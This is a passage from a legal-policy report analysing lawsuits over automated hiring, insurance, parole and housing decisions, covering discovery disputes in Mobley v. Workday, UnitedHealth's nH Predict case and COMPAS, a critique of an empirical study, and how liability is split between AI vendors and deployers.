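| Comparable cases | The tool treats similar people differently or disadvantages a group | Why it does so |

Suppose Marian Kopec, the invented payroll clerk, learns that she scored 41 and needed 60. That proves only that the software rated her badly. Her inputs might show that it had recorded 3 years of experience instead of 30, and rerunning the software with the right number would show whether the mistake kept her from getting an interview. If her inputs were correct, she would need other applicants' ages and scores to find out whether the software disadvantages older people.

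In federal court, Kopec can demand material that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. Judges weigh the cost of producing it against its likely value, and they also consider the stakes and which side already has the information. If the company refuses, she can file a motion to compel, which asks the judge to order it to comply.

### Workday's bias tests and its customers' data

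Mobley's lawyers asked Workday for "all applicant flow data", records of who applied and what happened to their applications. Workday replied that it did not own the data and that handing it over might violate privacy laws. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California told both sides to submit fuller arguments (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2025). Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided the dispute on May 29, 2026, and refused the two things that would have helped the plaintiffs most.

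The first was Workday's bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the facts behind them. The plaintiffs argued that the test data consisted of such facts and that Workday's lawyers had been giving business advice, according to HaystackID's *AI Governance*. Beeler sided with Workday. The company had told her that its lawyers selected the data, that the tests were for legal advice, and that it had not given the data to a regulator, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Beeler also held that Workday did not give up the privilege by publicly mentioning its testing in an "AI Fact Sheet".

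Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. A party has to produce only what it possesses or controls. Under Workday's contracts, customers own their data, but Workday may hand it over if a court orders it to. She held that this permission didn't amount to control, because Workday had no right to obtain the data whenever it wanted.

The plaintiffs could subpoena the employers instead, but some of the employers they had already subpoenaed told them to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to resolve this together. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers that they may have to answer a subpoena themselves if their contract protects the vendor. Britain's Post Office likewise resisted disclosing a log of known errors in accounting software that another company had supplied.

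A real disparity can be hard to detect when plaintiffs have to collect data from one employer at a time. Suppose a tool advances 44% of applicants under 40 and 40% of older ones. Each group needs about 1,200 people before that gap reaches two standard errors. If a typical employer has 200 applicants in each group, the plaintiffs need records from about six employers. They should compare older and younger applicants within each employer before combining the results, because some employers may attract more older applicants and also reject more people of every age.

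Beeler did order Workday to produce the reports on its own workforce that it had prepared for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors. Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers, so she considered the reports relevant to what the company knew about possible disparities. But they are a poor substitute for the data she refused the plaintiffs, because they cover only one employer. The commission's standard report also counts employees by race, sex and type of job, but not by age, the basis of the only claim the court has certified.

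The plaintiffs also need to know which software processed each application. Workday's Candidate Skills Match compares an applicant's skills with those a job requires. In 2024 the company bought HiredScore and began offering two more tools, one to review candidates and one to suggest people for open jobs. A test of the current products may reveal little about a rejection in 2022.

### Would disclosure discourage honest testing?

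The best argument for protecting bias tests from disclosure is that companies might otherwise stop running them. A vendor that tests for a racial gap and finds one has created evidence for its opponents, which it could have avoided by not testing. Lawyers also need to know about a problem before they can advise a client to fix it.

Companies have other reasons to test. CDF Labor Law recommends regular, well-documented tests so employers can find problems before a plaintiff or regulator does. It also warns that if an employer doesn't keep data on group differences, a plaintiff or agency may be able to infer that the tool was harmful.

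Privilege can also make the tests less useful. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays confidential. If a company then shows the results only to people giving legal advice, the engineers who could fix the tool may never see them. A company can also advertise its tests to reassure customers, even though nobody outside can check the results.

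The business news site PYMNTS, summarizing legal commentary, says a company could lose privilege over its tests by running them mainly for business reasons, leaving the work to outside consultants or showing the results to a regulator. Even when a test is privileged, the data behind it remains open to discovery. If lawyers select 50,000 job applications for a test, they may be able to keep the selection and the results secret, but the applications do not become privileged. A reasonable compromise would be to protect the lawyers' analysis and give the plaintiffs the raw records for a test of their own. In *Mobley*, the plaintiffs would need to get those records from the employers, since Workday doesn't have to supply them.

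### What UnitedHealth had to disclose about nH Predict

UnitedHealth's main arguments were about relevance and cost. In August 2025 it asked to split discovery into two stages. The first would cover only whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in decisions about the eight named plaintiffs, and the company would then move for summary judgment. Discovery involving experts and other patients would follow if the claims survived that motion.

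In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* (2025), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to split discovery into two stages. She reasoned that splitting it would save money only if UnitedHealth won at the first stage. If it lost, the plaintiffs would have to go through discovery and summary judgment twice. The stages would also overlap, because evidence about how the company used the algorithmic tool matters both to the named plaintiffs' claims and to whether other patients' cases are similar. She also noted that UnitedHealth had resisted discovery from the start of the case.

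UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that the company had produced nearly 55,000 pages by February 2026. The company called the plaintiffs' further requests a "fishing expedition". It objected to searching records from before July 2019, when it began using nH Predict, because the search could expose the health data of people insured by other companies or require expensive redaction. It also said thousands of employees had been involved in decisions to end coverage.

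Elkins divided the requests in March 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

| Subject | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and who developed it | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
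| Policies and training | Records on nursing-home claims since January 2017 | Records on two kinds of facility where the company does not use the tool |
| Money | Expected savings on care after a hospital stay, and documents on buying naviHealth to handle those claims | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
| Oversight | Papers and members of the internal AI Review Board, and government investigations of AI in these claims | Internal investigations into other AI tools |
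| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of people who recommend care, and who decided to end coverage for 300 patients | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees, and the names of everyone who decided to end coverage |

The judge allowed the older records because the plaintiffs can use them to see what changed when UnitedHealth adopted the tool. She cited a 2024 Senate report, which found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That increase is a good reason to compare the company's instructions to staff before and after the change, though it doesn't show which denials were wrong.

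Elkins denied the plaintiffs the source code because it was irrelevant to the contract claims, and she did not rule on whether it was a trade secret. The plaintiffs have to show who made the decisions, which they can do without knowing how accurate nH Predict was. A court could reach a different result in a discrimination case, where the weight given to each factor might be central. The earlier preemption ruling limited the case to promises in the plan documents, which also made it harder to find out how well the tool worked.

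The plaintiffs can still compare nH Predict's estimates with the dates when coverage ended, if they get both for enough patients. But UnitedHealth Group says that its care coordinators use the tool to help choose when to review a patient's case, and that only doctors can deny coverage. This complicates the comparison because, if reviews take place on day 19 of stays that the tool predicted would last 20 days, many denials will fall close to day 20 even if doctors consider every patient carefully.

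The plaintiffs therefore also need records of the reviews that led to more care. If 1,000 patients had reviews near their predicted date and 600 of them got more days of care, the estimate probably worked as a reminder to check. If only 20 did, it worked much more like a limit.

If the 300 patients are chosen at random, plaintiffs could use them to estimate how often something happened to within about six percentage points. Elkins did not specify how to choose them, and a sample that either side picked to suit its case would be much less reliable. She gave UnitedHealth 21 days to produce everything and later extended the deadline in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026).

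### Trade secrets and the COMPAS risk score

A group of people serving life sentences in New York for crimes they committed as children got access to a model. They sued the state's parole board in 2018, alleging that it denied them a meaningful chance of release. One complaint concerned COMPAS, vendor Northpointe's tool for estimating the risk that someone will commit another crime. The board must consider COMPAS scores. The plaintiffs alleged that COMPAS sometimes counted youth against them and that the board did not know how the tool treated age.

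Northpointe had already disclosed that age was an input, but not how much weight it carried. In February 2021, Magistrate Judge Judith McCarthy ordered the company to hand over the statistical models behind two of its risk scores and the data it had used to build them. With such a model, an expert can calculate exactly how much being younger raises a score. If each additional year of age lowered a score by 0.05 and each past arrest raised it by 0.1, a 20-year-old would get the same score as a 40-year-old with ten more arrests.

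Northpointe said these were its most valuable trade secrets. It especially objected to letting the plaintiffs' expert, Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, see them, because she had publicly criticized COMPAS and said the company should be put out of business. Northpointe argued that giving her access "would threaten [its] very existence", and that the models were barely relevant, since only one of the eight plaintiffs had a high risk score.

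In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), Judge McCarthy of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected objections to giving Northpointe's trade secrets to the plaintiffs' expert, Rudin. Trade secrets have no absolute protection in discovery, so McCarthy weighed the plaintiffs' need for the material against the risk to Northpointe. The plaintiffs' lawyers could not understand the models without an expert. Rudin had never worked for a competitor and had sworn to keep the material confidential. If she broke that promise, the harm would be financial and the court could order compensation. The plaintiffs' low scores did not rule out that the formula penalized youth, because their other answers could have kept the totals down.

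Only eight named lawyers and Rudin could see the material, and nobody could discuss it with the plaintiffs or file it publicly. Rudin had to read it on paper, without copying or scanning it, and destroy her notes when the case ended. Such limits can make access "for experts only" much less useful than it seems. Paper is good enough for a list of weights, but it is nearly useless for a large set of offenders' records, which an expert normally needs to load into a computer to check.

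Secrecy also limits what the public learns. Protective orders are court orders that keep discovery material confidential. Stanford Law School's *The Litigation Transparency Project* found that parties often don't contest these orders and that their use has grown beyond legitimate purposes. In *Flores*, McCarthy let only lawyers and experts see the models, and the plaintiffs and Northpointe then agreed on the detailed terms of the order. If Rudin found a serious flaw, other people with COMPAS scores might never hear of it.

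In February 2023 the trial judge told the two sides to discuss a settlement and postponed deciding on a class action. They were in mediation that May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford*, which still lists the case as ongoing.

### Do plaintiffs with access win more often?

Stewart tried to measure how much access to evidence about a system matters by comparing 168 legal cases over automated decisions from 2012 to 2025. Plaintiffs with at least partial access succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases (93%), while those without access succeeded in 1 of 11 (9%). In that one case, California reversed its decisions under public and political pressure. A success could be a court victory, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

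The gap is much less informative than it looks, mainly because of what counted as partial access. That category includes 58 of the 109 cases, and a borderline case qualified if the plaintiff could make a specific, testable claim, such as that the system penalized applicants over 50. The iTutorGroup applicant could have made such a claim after submitting two applications with different birth dates, without seeing any company documents. Plaintiffs with specific claims are also more likely to win for other reasons.

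Stewart codes six lawsuits against online platforms as having full access and says the plaintiffs lost because of Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. But the Supreme Court decided two of the six, *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Twitter v. Taamneh*, while the companies were still trying to have the cases dismissed, before any court had examined the algorithms. It also decided *Taamneh* without relying on Section 230.

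The table shows how the results would change if some of these cases belonged in the group without access.

| How the cases are sorted | Success with access | Success without access |
|---|---|---|
| Stewart's coding | 101 of 109 (93%) | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Platform cases moved to "no access" | 101 of 103 (98%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Half of the partial-access successes moved | 73 of 81 (90%) | 29 of 39 (74%) |
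| All partial-access cases moved | 45 of 51 (88%) | 57 of 69 (83%) |

Moving the platform cases widens the gap slightly, but it removes Stewart's evidence that plaintiffs can fully examine an algorithm and still lose because of legal immunity. Moving the partial-access cases nearly eliminates the gap. Some of those plaintiffs surely did get useful records, so the last row is too pessimistic. It is hard to know which row is most accurate without a second researcher's reading of the cases.

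Stewart coded all the cases alone. Stewart recoded 50 of them two weeks later and gave 47 the same access level, which shows that Stewart applied the rules consistently but not that another person would agree. Some of the totals also conflict: the main table has 120 resolved cases, while two later tables have 121. Leaving out the platforms, the number of plaintiffs who lost despite having access is two in the main table, one in a later passage and three in another. These discrepancies are too small to explain the gap, but they make the exact percentages unreliable.

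The way Stewart found cases also favors successful ones. The study took consent decrees, larger settlements and formal findings from regulators' published enforcement actions, and all of these count as successes. Investigations that regulators dropped would not appear. Plaintiffs who lose on a motion to dismiss usually haven't reached discovery, so losing early can be the reason they have no access. Of the 28 cases without access, 17 were still unresolved.

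Stewart acknowledges that strong cases may be more likely both to get evidence and to win, and does not claim that getting evidence causes plaintiffs to win. The study reasonably supports the narrower claim that plaintiffs rarely win when they can say nothing specific about how a system behaved. It gives little idea of how many more plaintiffs would win if courts ordered more disclosure.

### A right to test the system

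Stewart proposes letting people test a system before they sue. Someone with an adverse decision would have 30 days to request access to a separate copy of the model that made it. They could change details of their application, up to 50 times, and see the new scores without seeing the code. Any of these results would be grounds for an appeal:

- A change that should not matter turns a rejection into an acceptance, or the reverse.
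- It moves the person's ranking by more than 15 percentile points.
- It moves the ranking by more than 5 points when the person is within 10 points of the cutoff.
- At least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination, such as lower scores for terms associated with age.

In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old applicant scores 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. It might argue that the model may have treated the later date as a sign of more recent training, or that the score may have changed because the résumé now listed jobs that began before graduation. A fair test would have to keep the rest of the application consistent with the new date.

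With 50 attempts, some applicants would also find a large change by luck. If each harmless edit had a 2% chance of moving the ranking by more than 15 points, the chance of at least one such result would be

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

This assumes that the edits are independent. The problem may not matter much if the model is erratic, because a tool that changes people's results so much over trivial edits is bad anyway. But such a change would be weak evidence of discrimination. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring people to choose their tests in advance or repeat any test that gives a surprising result.

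Companies would worry that applicants could work out how to beat the system. Stewart replies that 50 queries are too few to map a complex model, and that fair housing groups have long sent out testers with similar applications. The first argument is weaker if people cooperate, because a thousand rejected applicants with 50 queries each could make 50,000 together. Stewart also wants testers to share patterns so that they can find widespread discrimination.

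A company might also make the test copy behave better than the real system, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. Stewart's safeguards include unannounced audits, records of how the system handles test queries, and penalties for treating those queries differently from real ones.

The right would help most where one person's details determine the result. Recipients in Idaho could have entered their old answers into the new formula and seen that their budgets still fell. The plaintiffs in the SafeRent case alleged that its score ignored vouchers, even though a housing agency pays much of a voucher holder's rent. If so, a tenant could have shown it by adding a voucher and seeing that the score did not rise. Stewart's triggers detect only changes, so they would miss this. Altering inputs would also not reveal what UnitedHealth's staff did with nH Predict's estimates, so the patients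 still need the company's records.

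## Who is liable when one company builds the system and another uses it?

Plaintiffs who obtain records about an automated decision often find that several companies shaped it. An employer may say it relied on a vendor's score, and the vendor may answer that the employer chose how to use the score. Courts have let people sue vendors under several legal theories, but they have ruled on the evidence in few of these cases. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the court will hold a hearing on March 9, 2027 on whether job applicants can sue the vendor as a group.

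### How companies share control of a decision

Suppose the hospital chain that rejected Marian Kopec, the fictional payroll clerk, used a vendor's tool to rank applicants. The vendor built the tool on another company's language model, and a data supplier provided records of applicants' past jobs.

| Company | What it controls | Whom it can blame |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The general model and its training | The vendor, for using the model to rank people |
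| Data supplier | The records it collects and sells | The vendor, for relying on them without checking |
| Vendor | The scoring method, the default settings and the tests | The developer for the model, or the hospital for its settings |
| Deployer (the hospital) | Whether to use the tool, the cutoff and the final decision | The vendor, for scores that the hospital cannot check |

Each of them may be partly right. Suppose the tool gives applicants under 40 an average score of 60 and equally qualified older applicants an average of 55. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. The harm then depends on the score an employer requires for an interview.

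| Cutoff | Under 40 interviewed | 40 and over interviewed | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98% | 95% | 0.97 |
| 45 | 84% | 75% | 0.89 |
| 60 | 50% | 37% | 0.74 |
| 75 | 16% | 9% | 0.57 |

Every employer that uses the software gets the same biased scores, with older applicants scoring five points lower than younger ones. This barely affects older applicants when an employer rejects only the lowest scorers, but an employer that interviews only the top scorers picks them at little more than half the rate of younger applicants. The vendor can correct the gap, but the employer sets the cutoff. Both may miss the problem, because the employer doesn't know how the software calculates scores and the vendor may not know who got an interview.

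### When a vendor is an employer's agent

Federal job discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted one of Derek Mobley's counterarguments, that Workday could be covered as an agent of employers. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Lin held that a company can be an agent if employers hand over to it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She relied partly on a 1982 case in which an appeals court held a benefits administrator liable for calculating pensions from tables favoring men, although it did not employ the workers.

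Lin compared Workday with companies that make spreadsheet and email software. An employer could sort applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and reject everyone over 40, or send its rejections by email. Neither company would be an agent, because its program takes no part in choosing whom to reject. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools do take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

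At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that nobody could sue employers for intentional discrimination unless the employers knew about this. Lin reasoned that if the vendor could not be an agent, apparently nobody would be liable. This is a strong argument for her reading, since otherwise a vendor could sell a discriminatory tool to hundreds of unsuspecting employers without breaking these laws.

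The theory stretches the usual meaning of "agent", which is someone who acts under another's control. One of Lin's reasons for letting people sue Workday separately was that its customers allegedly did not control its tools tightly. Workday could fairly reply that a company free of its customers' control looks more like an ordinary seller. In the discrimination cases Lin cited, the courts gave more weight to the job an employer had delegated than to how closely it supervised the work, but these were appeals courts in other parts of the country.

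She dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed his disparate treatment claims. Mobley argued that Workday knew its tools harmed protected groups, but that would not show that Workday intended the harm.

The disparate impact claims survived largely because Mobley said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and had never been hired. One was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing similar work as a contractor. Workday's overall offer rate gives a rough sense of how unusual his record is. The plaintiffs later cited testimony that its recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).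 If every application had that chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. If the chance were 2%, about 13% of them would get none. Mobley's record was a reasonable basis for starting discovery, but it is weak evidence about the software.

### The 2025 age collective

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily approved a collective action on the age claim, so other applicants aged 40 and over could join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) limits membership to people who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020. Workday's AI must also have "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" the application without recommending the person, and either passed that result to the employer or rejected the person automatically. The collective excludes people whom an employer screened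 using only its own criteria.

Workday objected that the collective had no members because the company does not recommend anyone. But its Candidate Skills Match tool rates applicants on a scale that includes "strong", "good", "fair" and "low". Lin thought a "low" rating could count as a refusal to recommend, and told the two sides to work out which ratings would count.

Workday also argued that the applicants had different qualifications and that employers used its features differently. Lin replied that all the applicants shared the same central question of whether the AI puts people over 40 at a disadvantage. She cited a lawsuit against Costco in which a court had accepted nationwide statistics on promotions, even though some regions showed no sign of discrimination. Unqualified applicants could also belong to the collective, because having to compete on unfair terms is itself an injury.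 They might not qualify for damages, but a court could settle that after deciding whether the tools discriminated.

Lin applied a lenient standard and weighed little evidence. A Workday spokesperson called the decision a "preliminary, procedural ruling" based on allegations, according to the television station KEYT.

### The rulings of March and June 2026

Workday next argued that the federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. It reasoned that the existing law left applicants out because Congress had considered an amendment to cover them and had not passed it. HR Dive reports that Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, noting that the Supreme Court had turned down similar ones. Workday also pointed to a 2024 Supreme Court decision that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of a statute. Bussing explains that the decision still allows judges to agree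 with the agency.

In July the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to let Workday appeal this question immediately. The question remains a serious risk for the plaintiffs. If the appeals court that covers California agreed with the two that have ruled against applicants, the age claim would fail no matter how biased the tools were.

The March order also dismissed the claims under California's discrimination law because the plaintiffs had not explained how their rejections were connected to California. The plaintiffs then alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, and on June 22 Lin let the claims proceed. Workday had argued that the law does not protect people who live outside California and apply for jobs outside the state, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening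 Tools* (2026). Lin answered that California law covers a company's conduct inside the state wherever the applicant lives.

*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that Lin relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 case about a company that carried out medical screenings for employers. In *Raines*, the California Supreme Court held that such an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove first that a particular employer broke the law. That requirement had defeated Mobley's earlier California claim, which accused Workday of helping employers discriminate without naming an employer that had done so.

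The plaintiffs also lost on two points in June, when Lin dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants and struck a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it screens its own job applicants with these tools. The plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add either one.

### Workday's case against a group lawsuit

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to reject the plaintiffs' request for a class action and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Breaking it up would force the members to sue one by one, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

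Workday's central argument is that it does not decide who gets a job. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says more than 11,500 organizations use its software and each turns on and configures its features. Recruiters and hiring managers then choose whom to reject. One recruiter might ignore the ratings while another interviews only applicants rated "strong". Workday would look like an agent of the second recruiter's employer but not the first's, so it argues that a court could judge agency only job by job.

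The plaintiffs challenge Candidate Skills Match and two other features, Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday says that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data. If so, a flaw in one would be weak evidence of flaws in the others.

Workday also challenges the collective, saying there is "no evidence" that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined, or that it injured any of them. In their declarations, applicants describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data from discovery contains no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If that is accurate, the plaintiffs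 lack the statistics they need to win the only claim Lin has so far allowed them to bring as a group.

### The applicants' case for suing together

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. They allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, and that the AI therefore learns to favor people who resemble the current staff. Workday denies this and says its tools assess only qualifications.

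If the training does create a bias, the plaintiffs can argue that they all faced the same bias, however recruiters used the scores. In the invented example above, the four cutoffs harm older applicants to very different degrees, but all of the harm starts with the same five-point gap, which an expert could measure once. A court would still have to work out what each person lost, but it could do that at a later stage of the case.

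Both sides can cite *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). The Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Wal-Mart together over pay and promotions, because thousands of local managers had made those decisions. It also accepted that a biased test could justify a class action by everyone who took it. The applicants need to show that Workday's scores work like such a test, and Workday needs to show that the recruiters' discretion matters more.

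The comparison between the 112 employers and the nearly 500 is less damaging than it looks, because most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence, and people would report both from each group. A better test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at each kind of employer. The figures also suggest that many members did encounter the software. About 18% of these employers had switched on a challenged feature, so a person who applied to ten of them at random would have an 87% chance of applying to at least one that had. The true chance of being scored is lower if employers used the features for only some jobs.

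The plaintiffs still need records to prove who was scored, and they have struggled to get them. In May 2026 the court refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. Strydom (2026) reports in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that in July the court also rejected the argument that Workday possesses the data because it is stored on Workday's servers. The plaintiffs carry the burden of proof, but the gap in the evidence results partly from how Workday's contracts divide control of the data, and it doesn't show whether the tools are fair.

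Most applicants will not sue unless they can sue as a group. But the class action will be harder to get than the 2025 collective was, because to claim damages as a class, the plaintiffs must show that their shared questions outweigh the individual ones. Lin did not require this for the collective. A narrower class, such as applicants whom Candidate Skills Match rated "low", would avoid many of Workday's objections.

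### A vendor that won because the landlord chose the settings

The argument that customers make the decisions has already succeeded at trial, in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic*. In 2016 Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move into her apartment in Connecticut. An accident had left him unable to walk, speak or care for himself. The property manager, WinnResidential, turned him down after CoreLogic's screening product, CrimSAFE, reported a disqualifying criminal record. The record was a pre-accident shoplifting charge that had not led to a conviction.

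The court let housing discrimination claims proceed in 2019, partly because CoreLogic had advertised its skill at interpreting criminal records for landlords. In July 2023, after hearing the evidence, it ruled for CoreLogic on those claims. WinnResidential had chosen which kinds of crime counted and how many years back to look. It had also chosen to hide the details of the records from its leasing staff, so they could not see how minor the charge was. The court concluded that the landlord, not CoreLogic, had made the housing unavailable.

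Arroyo did better under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The court held that CoreLogic had violated the act by making it too hard for her, as her son's legal conservator, to get his file. CoreLogic could not blame the landlord, because the act requires the company that compiles a report to disclose it.

The case went to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Connecticut. The plaintiffs' best argument there is that the Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "make unavailable or deny" a home for discriminatory reasons, and its wording does not limit this to landlords. A label such as "disqualifying" could easily lead a leasing agent to reject someone, especially when the agent can't see the record behind it.

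CoreLogic's victory does not necessarily help Workday. CrimSAFE was rather like the spreadsheet in Lin's comparison because it applied categories and time limits that the landlord had picked. Workday's tools allegedly evaluate applicants on their own. SafeRent's tenant score, with its secret weights, was closer to Workday's tools in this respect.

### Contractors that worked for a state

In *Cahoo v. SAS*, people whom Michigan's unemployment agency had accused of fraud sued agency officials and the companies that had worked on MiDAS, including SAS, Fast Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions. Due process binds governments, so the claimants had to show that these private companies had in effect acted for the state. In 2018 a federal judge let part of the case against the companies go ahead, and in 2019 an appeals court refused to give the officials immunity from the due process claim.

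The claimants also had to connect each contractor to the accusations against them. MiDAS combined the work of several companies with rules that the agency had approved. Someone accused because the system averaged their wages could hardly blame a company that supplied a separate tool for spotting suspicious patterns. No court in the case found that any contractor had violated a claimant's rights.

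Claimants got much further against the state, which agreed to pay $20 million in *Bauserman*. A major advantage of suing the deployer is that claimants did not have to work out who had built what, because the state was responsible for its accusations however it had divided up the work.

### Treating a hiring score as a credit report

Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the hiring software company Eightfold in a California state court in January 2026 on grounds that don't depend on who made the hiring decision. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants from outside sources and gives employers a score from zero to five for how well each person suits a job. They argue that this makes the score a consumer report, like the reports TransUnion sold to lenders. If so, Eightfold would have to let applicants see what it had compiled and correct the mistakes.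 The company has denied scraping social media and says it uses data that applicants share or its customers provide.

This theory appeals to the plaintiffs because they do not need to prove discrimination or show that an employer relied on the score. For willful violations, people can claim between $100 and $1,000 each without proving a financial loss, so a class action over millions of reports could be extremely expensive for a vendor. If the case moved to federal court, though, the plaintiffs would need to show a concrete injury, which most of the class in the TransUnion case could not do.

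The biggest obstacle to treating Eightfold as a consumer reporting agency is *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019). The mortgage company Fannie Mae licensed software that helped lenders assess loan applications, and the software mistook a couple's earlier short sale for a foreclosure. The federal appeals court that covers California held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency, because the lenders were the ones using its software to assemble and evaluate the information. Eightfold can make the same argument about the employers that use its software.

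The plaintiffs can answer that Eightfold would be more than a software supplier because it allegedly adds its own information. Their case may therefore depend on where the data behind the scores came from. They also lost some official support in May 2025, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its October 2024 guidance that scores like these could be consumer reports.

### How contracts move the cost

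After a court decides who must pay the plaintiff, a contract between the companies can determine who bears the cost. In an indemnity, one company promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. A liability cap limits what one company can recover from the other, often to a year's fees.

Suppose the hospital chain pays its vendor $200,000 a year, and biased scores lead to a $5 million judgment for older applicants.

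| Contract terms | Whom the applicants sue | Vendor's final cost | Hospital's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor indemnifies the hospital, no cap | Hospital | $5 million | None |
| Vendor indemnifies the hospital, capped at a year's fees | Hospital | $200,000 | $4.8 million |
| No indemnity | Hospital | None | $5 million |
| Hospital indemnifies the vendor, no cap | Vendor | None | $5 million |

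Contracts usually favor the vendor. The contract-analysis company TermScout found that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 38% capped the customer's, according to figures Stanford Law School published in 2025.

A liability cap binds only the companies that agreed to it. Kopec never signed the hospital's contract, so the cap would not reduce her award if a court held the vendor directly liable to her. Lin's agency ruling therefore puts vendors at risk even if their contracts protect them well against their own customers.

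An employer that wants its vendor to share the cost of a federal discrimination judgment may need a contract that says so. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), an airline that had paid women less than men wanted the unions that had negotiated the wages to share the cost. The Supreme Court held that federal law gave the airline no right to make them contribute.

Even a vendor's written promise to cover an employer's legal losses, called an indemnity, may not hold up in court. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), an apartment owner tried to make its architect pay for buildings that people with disabilities could not use properly. A federal appeals court blocked the claim, reasoning that owners who could shift the whole cost would have less reason to obey the law. In *City of Los Angeles v. AECOM* (2017), the federal appeals court that covers California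 let the city pursue a contractor over a bus facility with similar problems, because the city wanted the contractor to pay only for the contractor's own mistakes. An indemnity limited to flaws in the vendor's software is probably easier to enforce than one that covers everything an employer does with it.

### Connecticut's rule on automated tools

Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, which took effect on October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims, according to Mills. If the hospital were in Connecticut, it could not defeat Kopec's claim by saying the software rejected her.

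The hospital's excuse would probably have failed under federal law anyway. The Supreme Court wrote in 1978 that an employer cannot avoid its responsibilities by delegating a discriminatory program to another company, and Lin applied the same principle to software. Connecticut's rule makes the principle explicit.

Even with a ban on this defense, Kopec would still have to prove that the tool discriminates against older people, and the ban would not give her the data to find out whether it does. The ban also would not by itself make the vendor liable.

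### Should the vendor, the deployer or both pay?

Deployers choose to use a tool and usually have the last chance to catch its mistakes. They are also much easier to identify than developers. Kopec knows which hospital rejected her but may never learn who supplied the software. An employer that expects to pay damages for discrimination has a good reason to demand test results before it buys a tool. But a small employer may have no way to check a secret model and little power to negotiate a standard contract.

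The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally put the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. When the scores are flawed, that is usually the vendor. Suppose a biased tool does $10,000 of harm at each of 500 employers, and finding and fixing the bias would cost $1 million. No single employer would spend $1 million to avoid a $10,000 loss, but a vendor liable for the whole $5 million would fix the tool for all of them.

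But if only vendors were liable, employers could choose extreme cutoffs or ignore a vendor's warnings without being liable for the results. Vendors would also have to charge careful customers for the behavior of careless ones. The case for liability is weakest against the developer of a general language model, because the developer may not know that someone is using the model to rank job applicants.

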